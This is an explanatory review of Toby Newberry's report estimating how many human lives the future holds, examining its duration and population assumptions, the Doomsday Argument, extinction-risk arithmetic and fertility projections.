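# Toby Newberry's "How many lives does the future hold?": how it estimates the number of future lives on Earth and beyond

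## What does the report estimate, and how does it go about it?

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Toby Newberry estimates how many human lives are still to come. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the report in May 2021 as Technical Report T2-2021. Newberry was then at another Oxford centre, the Future of Humanity Institute. He calls the text a working draft that probably contains errors.

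Newberry has two aims. His first is to give a robust defence of the claim that the future is vast "in expectation" even if humanity never leaves Earth. He estimates at least 100 trillion (10^14) further lives in that case, a thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. His second aim is to make an earnest guess at the true size of the future, including space settlement and minds running on computers. That guess is about 10^30 lives, more than a billion billion times the number so far, though he warns that it is less robust.

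The method is a single multiplication:

expected lives = duration in centuries × lives per century

For Earth, Newberry uses a duration of one million years (10,000 centuries), roughly how long humanity might last if only natural events could end it. He takes 11 billion lives per century from a United Nations projection of world population in 2100. Multiplying the two gives 110 trillion (1.1 × 10^14) future lives. This treats the number of people alive at one time as the number of lives in a century, which is exact only if everyone lives to a hundred. If people lived to eighty, a steady population of 11 billion would mean nearly 14 billion births a century, so the method underestimates the number of lives.

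An expected number is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 100 billion more people will live and a 10% chance that a quadrillion (10^15) will. The expected number is 0.9 × 100 billion plus 0.1 × 10^15, or about 100 trillion (10^14). The median is only 100 billion, a thousand times smaller. Someone can therefore accept Newberry's expected number of 10^14 and still think it very likely that far fewer people will live.

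Multiplying two averages also implicitly assumes that duration and population are uncorrelated. Suppose a future of 1,000 centuries with 1 billion lives in each is as likely as one of 19,000 centuries with 21 billion in each. The average duration is 10,000 centuries and the average population is 11 billion, as in Newberry's calculation, but the expected number of lives is 200 trillion, not the 110 trillion that multiplying the averages gives. If more populous futures tended to be shorter, multiplying the averages would give too high a number instead.

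### What counts as a life, and where

Newberry's unit is the "human-life-equivalent", which he shortens to "life". He expects the plain count of human lives to lose its relevance over long enough periods, because evolution or some other process will probably turn our descendants into something else. He therefore assumes that there will still be a morally meaningful unit worth one human life, even over cosmic time. A successor that lived for ten thousand years, or a mind that ran as a thousand copies, would have to be converted into some number of present-day lives, but Newberry leaves most questions about particular kinds of post-humanity out of scope. The assumption matters little for the next few thousand years, but estimates that span billions of years depend on it almost entirely.

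He then sorts futures by how far humanity finally spreads: Earth alone, the Solar System, the Milky Way, or the "affectable universe", the part of the universe our actions could still influence. Each region includes the ones before it, and the reader assigns a probability to each being the furthest humanity reaches, so the four probabilities add up to 1. To account for digital persons, all four estimates are multiplied by a factor based on what fraction of humanity's resources the reader thinks will support them, and how many digital lives could run on the resources one biological life needs. A Monte Carlo model, which draws many random values from the input ranges and averages the results, turns these choices into an expected number of future lives. Newberry leaves out futures that would barely change the total, such as one in which Earth is gone and humanity never settles beyond Mars.

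### Earlier figures

Newberry's claim that there were "no serious pre-existing attempts" to estimate the expected number of future lives is too strong for the Earth-bound case. Decades earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) did the same multiplication in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* and arrived at some 500 trillion people yet to come. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) did it again in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to estimate the cost-effectiveness of protection against engineered pandemics. Like Newberry, they took their duration from the lifespans of species, and their answer is within a factor of two of his.

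In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a larger number by assuming that humanity lasts as long as the planet stays habitable. He supposed that one billion people could live on Earth sustainably for another billion years.

| Source | People at a time | Duration | Future lives on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan | about 5 billion (implied) | 10 million years | 5 × 10^14 |
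| Bostrom | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 10^16 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 10 billion | 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Newberry | 11 billion | 1 million years | 1.1 × 10^14 |

The closest precedent Newberry finds is in a later book of Bostrom's, *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculated that at least 10^35 human lives could exist within known physical limits, and at least 10^58 if digital persons are included. Newberry objects that Bostrom estimated how many people could exist rather than how many to expect. He also considers the figures extremely conservative, because Bostrom assumed only a billion lives per century in each star system, fewer than almost any estimate of what Earth can sustain.

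Treating the number of lives the future could hold as the number to expect can inflate the value of reducing existential risk. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom began with a "potential" for 10^16 lives, then a few lines later treated that number as the expected loss from an existential catastrophe. He concluded that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This calculation works only if humanity, once past the danger, is sure to last the full billion years. Thorstad (2023) showed in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long (ten million centuries) requires a risk per century of no more than about two in a million.

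Thorstad objects that the figures other philosophers took from Newberry's report describe feasible populations, with every region full to carrying capacity for as long as humanity lasts. When he recalculated them with a constant risk of extinction, the 10^14 lives on Earth fell to 4 × 10^10 at a risk of 20% per century, about 10^12 at 1%, and about 10^13 at 0.1%. This is because a constant risk r per century leaves an average of (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 4, 99 and 999 in the three cases, with 10 billion lives in each century.

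The charge seems to me-free arithmetic to hit the space scenarios much harder than Earth.

The charge applies much more strongly to the space scenarios than to Earth. On Earth, Newberry intends the million years as an average lifespan, and his population of 11 billion is a projection, well below many estimates of what the planet could hold. The average covers only natural risks, which is its weak point. He keeps it because he thinks lasting safety could lengthen the future far more than self-destruction could shorten it. Thorstad's constant risk is also a strong assumption, since he mostly sets aside the possibility that the danger will pass and the risk will stay low. Beyond Earth, though, Newberry explicitly assumes that humanity fills the Solar System to its carrying capacity. Multiplying that estimate by a credence gives an expected number of lives only if the credence is in a Solar System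 filled to capacity. A reader who uses her credence in settlement of any kind will get far too large an answer.

### The Doomsday Argument

The physicist Brandon Carter devised an argument that casts doubt on every estimate of this sort, whatever its inputs, and the philosopher John Leslie published the first clear account of it in 1989. If 10^14 people are still to come, everyone alive today is among roughly the first 0.1% of humans, whereas if humanity ends soon, our place in the order of births is ordinary. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, each of us should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist. Our early place is then evidence for a short future.

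Bostrom works through an example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In it, either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and the ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of only 5%. A person then takes into account that she is about the 60 billionth human. She is a thousand times more likely to have that rank if the total is 200 billion, because there are a thousand times fewer ranks. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98%, and the expected total falls from 190 trillion to just under 4 trillion.

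Newberry has three replies. The most important is that a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, cancels the effect. Under this assumption, each of us should reason as if we were picked at random from all *possible* observers, so our existence is evidence for futures with many people. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) multiplies the prior probability of each future by the number of people in it, then by the probability of one's birth rank, which is one divided by that same number. The two factors cancel, and the person in Bostrom's example is back at 5% and 95%.

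Olum illustrates the disagreement between self-sampling and self-indication with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Heads is then 99% probable under self-sampling, but still only 50% probable under self-indication. Which answer is right depends on whether you would have existed however the coin landed. If an experimenter had drawn her subjects at random from a large pool, your being among them would be evidence for the larger group, and Olum thinks our own existence is like that.

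This reply to the doomsday argument leads to a strange confidence in big numbers. Bostrom imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who faces two cosmological theories, one with a trillion times more observers than the other, and declares the larger a trillion times more likely before anyone has run an experiment. Olum largely accepts this, though he allows that a theory might deserve less prior credence in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. That exception is awkward for Newberry, because applying the same penalty to large human futures brings back the doomsday shift.

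The view that this assumption cancels the Doomsday Argument is respectable, but other writers contest it. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique from 2001, finds no compelling evidence for the assumption apart from its usefulness against the argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, goes further and reformulates the argument so that it gives the same result under either assumption. He averages over the ways observers might be spread through space, and finds that a preference for more observers in total doesn't change the number to expect here. He forecasts a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year, or about 18% over a century.

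Newberry's next reply is that the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite expected number of people, given infinite time. This holds for the version that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published independently in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If our position among all births is random, the chance that we fall in the first 1/k of them is 1/k, and this is also the chance that total births will exceed k times those so far. With 100 billion births so far, the total has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 10^14 (k = 1,000) and an even chance of staying below 200 billion. The mean is still infinite because the chance of exceeding a given total falls only in proportion to that total, so each further factor of ten in k adds the same amount to the average, about 230 billion births.

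That growth is slow, and any ceiling on total births stops it. If total births cannot exceed c times those so far, the mean is (1 + ln c) times those so far. With Bostrom's 10^58 lives as the ceiling, c is 10^47 and the mean is about 109 times past births, or 11 trillion, a tenth of Newberry's figure for Earth alone. Newberry's scenarios are all finite, so the infinite mean does not support them. The distribution's basis is also doubtful because, as Olum points out, it needs a prior that gives every factor of ten in duration the same chance, and such a prior cannot add up to 1 without arbitrary cut-offs.

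Lastly, Newberry replies that the argument only sets a prior, a starting probability that evidence about species, asteroids and the rest can override. This is a fair objection to Gott, who ignored whatever else we know about the thing whose lifetime he was predicting, and Bostrom makes much the same complaint. But Leslie's version starts with the ordinary evidence, as with the 5% and 95% above, and then adjusts for birth rank. To end up with even odds between 200 billion and 200 trillion, a person would have to start at a thousand to one in favour of the larger total, and nothing in Newberry's evidence about Earth supports such odds.

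Most of the defence therefore depends on the Self-Indication Assumption, but it does not require certainty in that assumption if one averages over the rival principles as one averages over possible futures. Someone who gives the assumption a credence of one in five, and otherwise fully accepts the Doomsday Argument, still gets an estimate of at least a fifth of the Earth-bound figure, or 22 trillion lives.

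## How long could humanity last on Earth?

The duration is by far the less certain of the two numbers that Newberry multiplies for Earth. The evidence he cites is compatible with anything from under 100,000 years to about 100 million. He starts with humanity's natural lifespan, or how long we could expect to last if only natural events could end us, and then considers whether the dangers we create should change the figure.

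### What 200,000 years of survival show

Nobody can count past human extinctions, and any list of natural hazards might leave one out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is a constant μ, then

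chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt is about 14 and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is one in ten. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. A longer record gives a tighter limit. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

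These are the probabilities that humanity would have survived given a certain level of risk. In a footnote, Newberry mistakes one for the probability of the risk itself, reporting a one in a million chance that the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 14,000. Calculating that probability also requires a prior. For example, someone who began with even odds between a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 and a negligible one would, after 200,000 years of survival, still give the higher risk a probability of about 9%.

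The record may also be biased. If a species needs a long time to become capable of dating its own fossils, then any species that does this calculation will find that it has a long past, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors test four models of how that ability might arise. In the simplest, it arises by chance at a constant rate, and the bias is small. Even if the ability is extremely slow to arise, the limit only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because in a very dangerous world the few species that develop the ability do so early. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and the ability normally took a million years to arise, a typical species that developed it would have a past of only about 1,000 years, compared with our 200,000.

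This reasoning fails if the ability cannot come early. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, no observer could have a shorter record, so we could learn nothing about the risk from ours. The authors find this implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving a fixed 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They think it overconfident to put the odds of science arising unusually fast even lower than that. They also point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is weaker support, since people who make art and advanced tools may still be very far from dating fossils.

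The records of other species are less affected by this bias, because the extinction of another mammal millions of years ago has little bearing on whether humans exist to study it.

### From a limit to a million years

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cite a high estimate of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years for mammals, which implies an average species lifespan of about 560,000 years. A lower estimate of 0.4 implies 2.5 million years. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, have a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years.

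One natural hazard, the smaller supervolcanic eruption, occurs more often than their limit on extinction risk. These eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, but they probably don't threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Newberry uses each body of evidence as a reference class, a group of similar cases whose record helps forecast a new one. He rounds the results to powers of ten:

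| Reference class | Duration in centuries | Future lives on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 10^3 | 10^13 |
| Hominins | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Mammals | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^16 |

The first row gives only 9.6 trillion lives (870 centuries with 11 billion lives in each), which is below Newberry's headline claim of "at least 100 trillion lives". It is a lower bound, because 87,000 years is the average lifespan at the highest extinction risk comfortably consistent with our survival so far. Still, our species' own record can't establish the headline claim without the other rows. The last row is closer to an upper bound, because it treats mass extinctions as the only threat, although most mammal species die out in the long intervals between them.

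Newberry takes the figure of one million years from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Newberry treats it as a reasonable summary of the evidence and does not derive it himself. It is close to the corrected hominin figure and at the bottom of the range he gives for mammals, 1 to 10 million years. He does not need to subtract the time humanity has already existed, because under a constant risk of extinction the expected remaining time is the same at any age.

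A million years is probably a cautious estimate of humanity's natural lifespan. Humans live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and number in the billions, all of which help protect a species from extinction. The lifespans of other hominin species may also be misleadingly short, because our ancestors probably drove some of them extinct.

### The habitable period

Earth could stay habitable for another billion years or so, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. Newberry mentions this only to show how far lasting safety could extend the human future, and his estimate of 10^14 lives doesn't depend on it. With 11 billion lives per century for that whole time, the total would be about 10^17, a thousand times his estimate.

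Other writers do use the habitable period. Thorstad reports that the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a population of 10 billion living on Earth for another 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10^16 lives. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, also uses 500 million years. He calls this figure conservative for how long our civilization could survive, but says it could be very optimistic for how long it will.

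Newberry's figure is effectively the same whether the true limit is 500 million years or a billion. At a constant extinction risk of one in a million per year, the chance of lasting 100 million years is e^(−100), or less than 1 in 10^43. The limit matters only if humanity reduces its extinction risk far below the natural level.

### Human-made risk

Humanity's two hundred thousand years of survival cannot rule out high risks from dangers our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than the natural risk over three centuries, if the natural risk is one in a million per year.

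Newberry concludes that the risk of extinction over the next century is most likely between 1% and 20%. The low end comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast in 2021 was 1% by 2100. The high end comes from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was 19% by 2100. Ord estimates a risk of about 17% over the next century, but for existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects but after which a great many people might still live.

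Newberry doesn't lower his estimate of a million years to account for any of this. He argues that a catastrophe can remove at most a million expected years, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. A 20% chance of extinction very soon would remove 200,000 expected years, which a 1 in 2,500 chance of lasting 500 million years would offset. Even if early extinction were 99% likely, a 0.2% chance of lasting that long would be enough to compensate.

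The arithmetic is right, but it applies the risk of human-made extinction only once, and if humanity survives, its expected future is the full million years. Thorstad's calculation applies the risk every century. If the risk is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. Adding up these chances gives his formula for the expected number of further centuries, (1 − r)/r.

The formula gives 10,000 centuries only if the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. A natural lifespan of a million years already implies that much risk from natural causes alone, so Newberry's figure holds only if there is no permanent human-made risk. A constant human-made risk of 0.1% per century, a tenth of the lowest estimate he cites, would cut the expected number of lives by about a factor of ten.

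Removing one danger doesn't help much either, as long as the others remain. If half of a 20% risk came from engineered pandemics and humanity eliminated that half forever, the expected number of further centuries would rise only from 4 to 9. To reach a million years, humanity would have to bring every serious danger under control and keep it there. Newberry's natural lifespan is a conservative estimate only if humanity has a reasonable chance of doing this.

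### How likely is lasting safety?

Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it raises the expected number of lives. If constant risks of 20%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century are equally likely, the average of the four expected durations is about 2,800 centuries, or 3 × 10^13 lives. Nine-tenths of that comes from the lowest risk. Putting the average risk of 5.3% into the formula instead would give only 18 centuries.

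The risk may also fall over time. In a 2022 comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Carl Shulman argues that it will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters. He also thinks that AI which reliably does what people want could block threats from AI that doesn't, and that AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the same forum, distinguishes dangers that recur, such as nuclear war, from those that humanity may have to get through only once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

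Even a modest chance of this kind of safety greatly increases the expected number of future lives. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and there is a 10% chance it then drops to 1 in 100,000 per century for good. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 8,000 expected centuries, or about 9 × 10^13 lives. The other 90%, where the risk stays at 20% forever, adds only 40 billion lives.

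However, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century is a tenth of the natural risk, so to reach it humanity would have to control its own weapons and technologies and also protect itself from most natural threats to its survival. The next table repeats the calculation for other credences and other levels of later risk.

| Risk per century after this one | 10% credence | 1% credence | 0.01% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
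| 1 in 10,000 (the natural level) | 9 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 | 10^11 |
| 1 in a million | 9 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^11 |

The results also depend on how soon the risk falls. If the 20% risk lasted for ten centuries instead of one, the chance of surviving that period would drop from 80% to 11%, and the 9 × 10^13 in the middle row would drop to about 10^13. Even if the risk later fell, a return to 20% in one century out of every thousand would limit the average remaining time to about 5,000 centuries, however safe the other 999 were.

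Thorstad's critics think that lasting safety deserves a credence of at least 1%, though they offer little support for the exact numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposes 5% or 10%, and when a reader asked why, the author replied that it was "just my subjective judgement". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing kills us before we achieve it, which together make 1%. A 1% chance of lasting a full billion years on Earth would still give 10^15 expected lives. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues more generally that a model can be 99% likely to be right and still have little influence on the expected value, if the remaining 1% belongs to a model with far higher stakes.

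Thorstad explains his doubts in *High risk, low reward*, which examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass. One is space settlement, which the Earth-bound scenario rules out. Another is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this too vague, and too weak where he can make it precise. Even for a country with only 5% of the world's population, uniting all nations under one government would multiply the number of people to protect by just twenty, but lasting safety would require risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

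The third ground is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the worst dangers come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, but each country would prefer to let the others pay. Tarsney adds that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the risks that worry us most today, so solving the known risks is only weak evidence that total risk will fall.

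These are good reasons not to be confident in lasting safety, but they don't show that we should think it extremely unlikely. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, which is central to the case Shulman and Bentham's Bulldog make.

He goes further in a December 2025 blog post, *The nontrivial probability gambit*. He argues that the optimists need four strong claims to be true together: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. He thinks this combination should not get a probability of 1% by default, and that even 10^−5 is not obviously warranted. Chappell replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration, and that he was not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right number is negligible.

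Newberry's estimate doesn't require every claim on Thorstad's list. High risk today matters to the argument Thorstad is really criticizing, that reducing this risk is extremely valuable. A count of future lives doesn't depend on it, and lower risk today would raise the estimate. The other claims are connected, because whatever made humanity thousands of times safer, such as a permanent and effective ban on the most dangerous weapons, might well keep it safe afterwards. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give too low an answer.

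If the risk of extinction is 20% this century, we reach Newberry's estimate of 110 trillion future lives by assigning a probability of about 12.5% to the risk then falling to 1 in 100,000 per century. If the later risk is instead 1 in a million per century, a probability of 1.25% is enough, but humanity would have to be safe enough to last 100 million years on average.

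## How many people would live on Earth in each century?

Newberry's estimate for Earth uses a figure of 11 billion lives per century, based on a 2019 United Nations projection that ends in 2100. He assumes the population then stays at 11 billion for the whole million years. He concedes this looks implausible at first, because the world population has rarely, if ever, held steady. He still considers 11 billion conservative, because he thinks Earth could support many more people.

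### From people alive to lives per century

Newberry's step from people alive to lives per century assumes lives of 100 years. In a steady population, the births each year equal the number of people divided by the average lifespan, so

lives per century = population × 100 / average lifespan in years

If people live to 80, the total over a million years rises from 110 trillion to 137.5 trillion. If they live to 120, it falls to about 92 trillion. These changes are small compared with the possible error in the estimate, which could be a factor of ten or more.

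Max Roser's *The future is vast* (Our World in Data, 2022) makes a similar calculation that includes the lifespan explicitly. Roser assumes that 11 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives 88 years. He subtracts humanity's first 200,000 years from the million, which leaves 800,000, and gets (800,000 / 88) × 11 billion, or 100 trillion births. This is close to Newberry's 110 trillion because the shorter lives almost make up for the shorter duration. The two estimates are not independent, since both use the UN's population projection and Ord's figure of a million years. Roser calls his scenario an illustration, not a prediction, and notes that a population of one billion would give only 9.1 trillion births.

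### What Earth could support

Newberry defends the figure of 11 billion by citing estimates of Earth's carrying capacity, the largest population that its resources can sustain. He writes that published estimates go as low as 2 billion, but that almost all exceed 4 billion and some reach hundreds or thousands of billions. He names no source for this range, though two well-known surveys found a similar spread. In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen collected estimates that ran from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion. In 2004 the economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld combined 69 studies to get a best estimate of 7.7 billion, with bounds of 0.65 billion and 98 billion.

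This evidence doesn't support Newberry's description of 11 billion as a "conservative lower bound". An estimate can be above 4 billion but well below 11 billion, as van den Bergh and Rietveld's best estimate is. The case for a higher capacity depends on technology continuing to increase what the planet can provide. The economist Kuruc (2026) offers some support for that view in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, where he argues that natural resources now limit human well-being only slightly, and less over time, so people would gain little from having more resources each if the population shrank.

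We can't predict Earth's population from its carrying capacity alone, even if that capacity is very high. For most of history, population stayed close to capacity. As Thorstad describes it, people wanted more children than they could feed, so whenever the economy grew, the population grew until incomes fell back towards subsistence. Industrial societies could feed far more people than they have, but their members choose smaller families.

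Newberry sometimes treats the number of people projected to live on Earth as the number it could hold. He introduces the 11 billion as a projection, then lists it in his summary table under "carrying capacity". When he turns to the Solar System, he writes that filling a region to capacity is "the same assumption made in the Earth-bound case". But the UN's demographers projected births and deaths rather than estimating how many people Earth could hold, and their later projections of births are lower.

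### Where the projections now point

The UN's central projection in its 2024 revision peaks at about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, short of 11 billion, and then declines (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a peak of only about 9 billion, around 2056.

The two projections differ mainly on when the world falls below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady. That number is about 2.1 in rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it near 2.2 for the world, because more children die young in poor countries. They think global fertility has already fallen to about that level, while the UN's central projection is that it will fall below replacement in two decades. Aris reports that the pair studied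 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

The height of the population peak hardly affects Newberry's estimate. Replacing 11 billion with 9 billion would lower his total by less than a fifth. The population after the peak matters far more, but most projections stop before the peak or soon after it.

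IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (November 2026) describes projections that go further, to 2300, by Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman. The population peaks around 2080, falls 2.4% by the end of the century, and then falls another 58% by 2300, to about 4.2 billion. KC's other scenarios range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion. The population in the highest scenario is 1.6 times that in the lowest in 2100, and 16 times by 2300.

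A steady population of 11 billion is within that range, but it poorly describes the central scenario, in which the population is still shrinking when the projection ends.

### What if fertility stays low?

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears project the population decline to its end. They wrote the chapter for supporters of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, and they cite Newberry's report as one of the calculations they have in mind. Their numbers come from a model they built with two colleagues, which *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes in full.

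The model tracks each group of people born in the same period as they age, have children and die. It follows the UN's 2022 projection for every country until 2100. After that, each country's fertility rates change by 3% every five years until they reach a chosen long-run level, and life expectancy rises to 100. Geruso and Spears report results for five long-run levels, each of which is already normal somewhere in the world. The last column below is calculated from their estimates of the share of all births that are still to come and the roughly 120 billion births so far.

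| Children per woman in the long run | Their example | Births fall below 10 million a year | Births still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 | about 36 billion |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 | about 26 billion |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 | about 21 billion |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 | about 20 billion |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 | about 20 billion |

If the whole world settled at the American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, more than four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. The number of future lives would be about 4,000 times smaller than Newberry's estimate.

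As long as fertility stays below replacement, each generation is smaller than the one before, so the number of future births is finite however long humanity could otherwise survive, and Newberry's million years no longer affect the total. Replacement takes about 2.05 children per woman when few children die. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is therefore 1.66 / 2.05, or 81%, as large as the last. About 135 million babies are born each year, or roughly 4 billion in a generation of 30 years. Adding up all the generations from there gives 4 billion / (1 − 0.81), or about 21 billion births. The full model gives somewhat more because world fertility doesn't fall to 1.66 until the next century. Even at 2.0 children per woman, the same calculation gives only about 160 billion.

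Thorstad uses this work to argue that philosophers' estimates of future lives are far too high. He writes that, under standard population models, humanity could not maintain even a constant population of ten billion, and there would be 20 to 30 billion future lives in total, before accounting for the risk of extinction.

That relies on the projections more than their makers do. Geruso and Spears ask what would happen *if* fertility stayed low, and they admit there is "something silly" about following the curve down forever. They follow it to show how quickly the population could become small enough to be in danger. Spears and colleagues add that demographers did not design such models for a world with very few people. Thorstad does tell his readers to allow for uncertainty, and adds that someone who rejects the pessimistic projections need not believe the planet will be filled to capacity.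 But Newberry's figure for Earth requires only 11 billion people, not a full planet.

The most cited forecast of whether fertility will stay low is by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who give a 90% chance that global fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and in 2300. Geruso and Spears present this as a 90% chance of *sustained* depopulation and a 10% chance of a reversal. That is a stronger claim, because fertility could be below replacement on both dates but above it for some of the time before 2300.

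There is no historical example of a lasting recovery from low fertility. Geruso and Spears looked at how many children women had over their whole lives in countries with good data. Among women born since 1950, that average has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them. This is good evidence about the coming decades but much weaker evidence about the coming millennia, because the 27 countries went through the same few decades of modern history and are hardly independent trials.

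### Could births recover?

Geruso and Spears argue that no known force would make fertility settle at replacement by itself, as some people expect. The world average is just the result of couples choosing the size of their own families. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for 50 years. Governments have had little success in raising fertility. Aris reports that Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

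A better argument for recovery is that some groups, such as the Amish, still have large families. If their children do too, these groups will make up a growing share of humanity until the world population starts to rise. Geruso and Spears answer that fertility is falling in these groups as well, and that many children leave the way of life they grew up in. They cite an estimate that differences in family size between groups raise a population's fertility by only 4% on average, which would lift a rate of 1.66 to about 1.73. They also cite simulations in which a small group with very high fertility takes around seven centuries to make a major difference to the world population. Thorstad thinks that leaves plenty of time for the group's norms to change.

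Newberry's estimate covers 10,000 centuries, so even seven centuries is a small part of it. A group of one million people that grew by 20% per generation would pass 11 billion in about 1,500 years. Most such groups may well lose their high fertility before then. But for the population never to recover, every such group would have to lose it, including any that formed at any point in humanity's future. The evidence that Geruso and Spears present suggests that a recovery by 2300 is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one by the year 5000.

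New technology might also make children easier to have and raise. Thorstad is sceptical, because birth rates kept falling despite washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours. These changes left most of the burden of parenthood in place. Geruso and Spears consider more radical possibilities, such as artificial wombs and robot nannies. They do not call these impossible, but they doubt that anyone should be confident of getting them within 300 years, before there are too few scientists and engineers to develop them. The number of digital persons, if they count, would not depend on human birth rates.

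A return to replacement fertility would stop the population's decline but not bring it back to 11 billion. Spears and colleagues calculate that the population would settle at about 8 billion if the return began in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it began in 2175, depending on how low fertility had fallen. Even differences of billions of people have only a modest effect on Newberry's estimate, because a steady population of 3 billion living to 100 would still add up to 3 × 10^13 lives over a million years.

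All this matters because the estimate is an average over possible futures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that fertility stays low for good and 30 billion more people are born, and a 10% chance that the population returns to a steady 11 billion for a million years. The expected number of lives is

0.9 × 30 billion + 0.1 × 110 trillion ≈ 11 trillion

This is a tenth of Newberry's figure, and almost all of it comes from the less likely future. For recovery to contribute no more than 30 billion expected lives, its probability would have to be below about 1 in 3,700. No demographic evidence supports a probability that low. The calculation assumes the million years, so any doubts about that duration reduce this result too.

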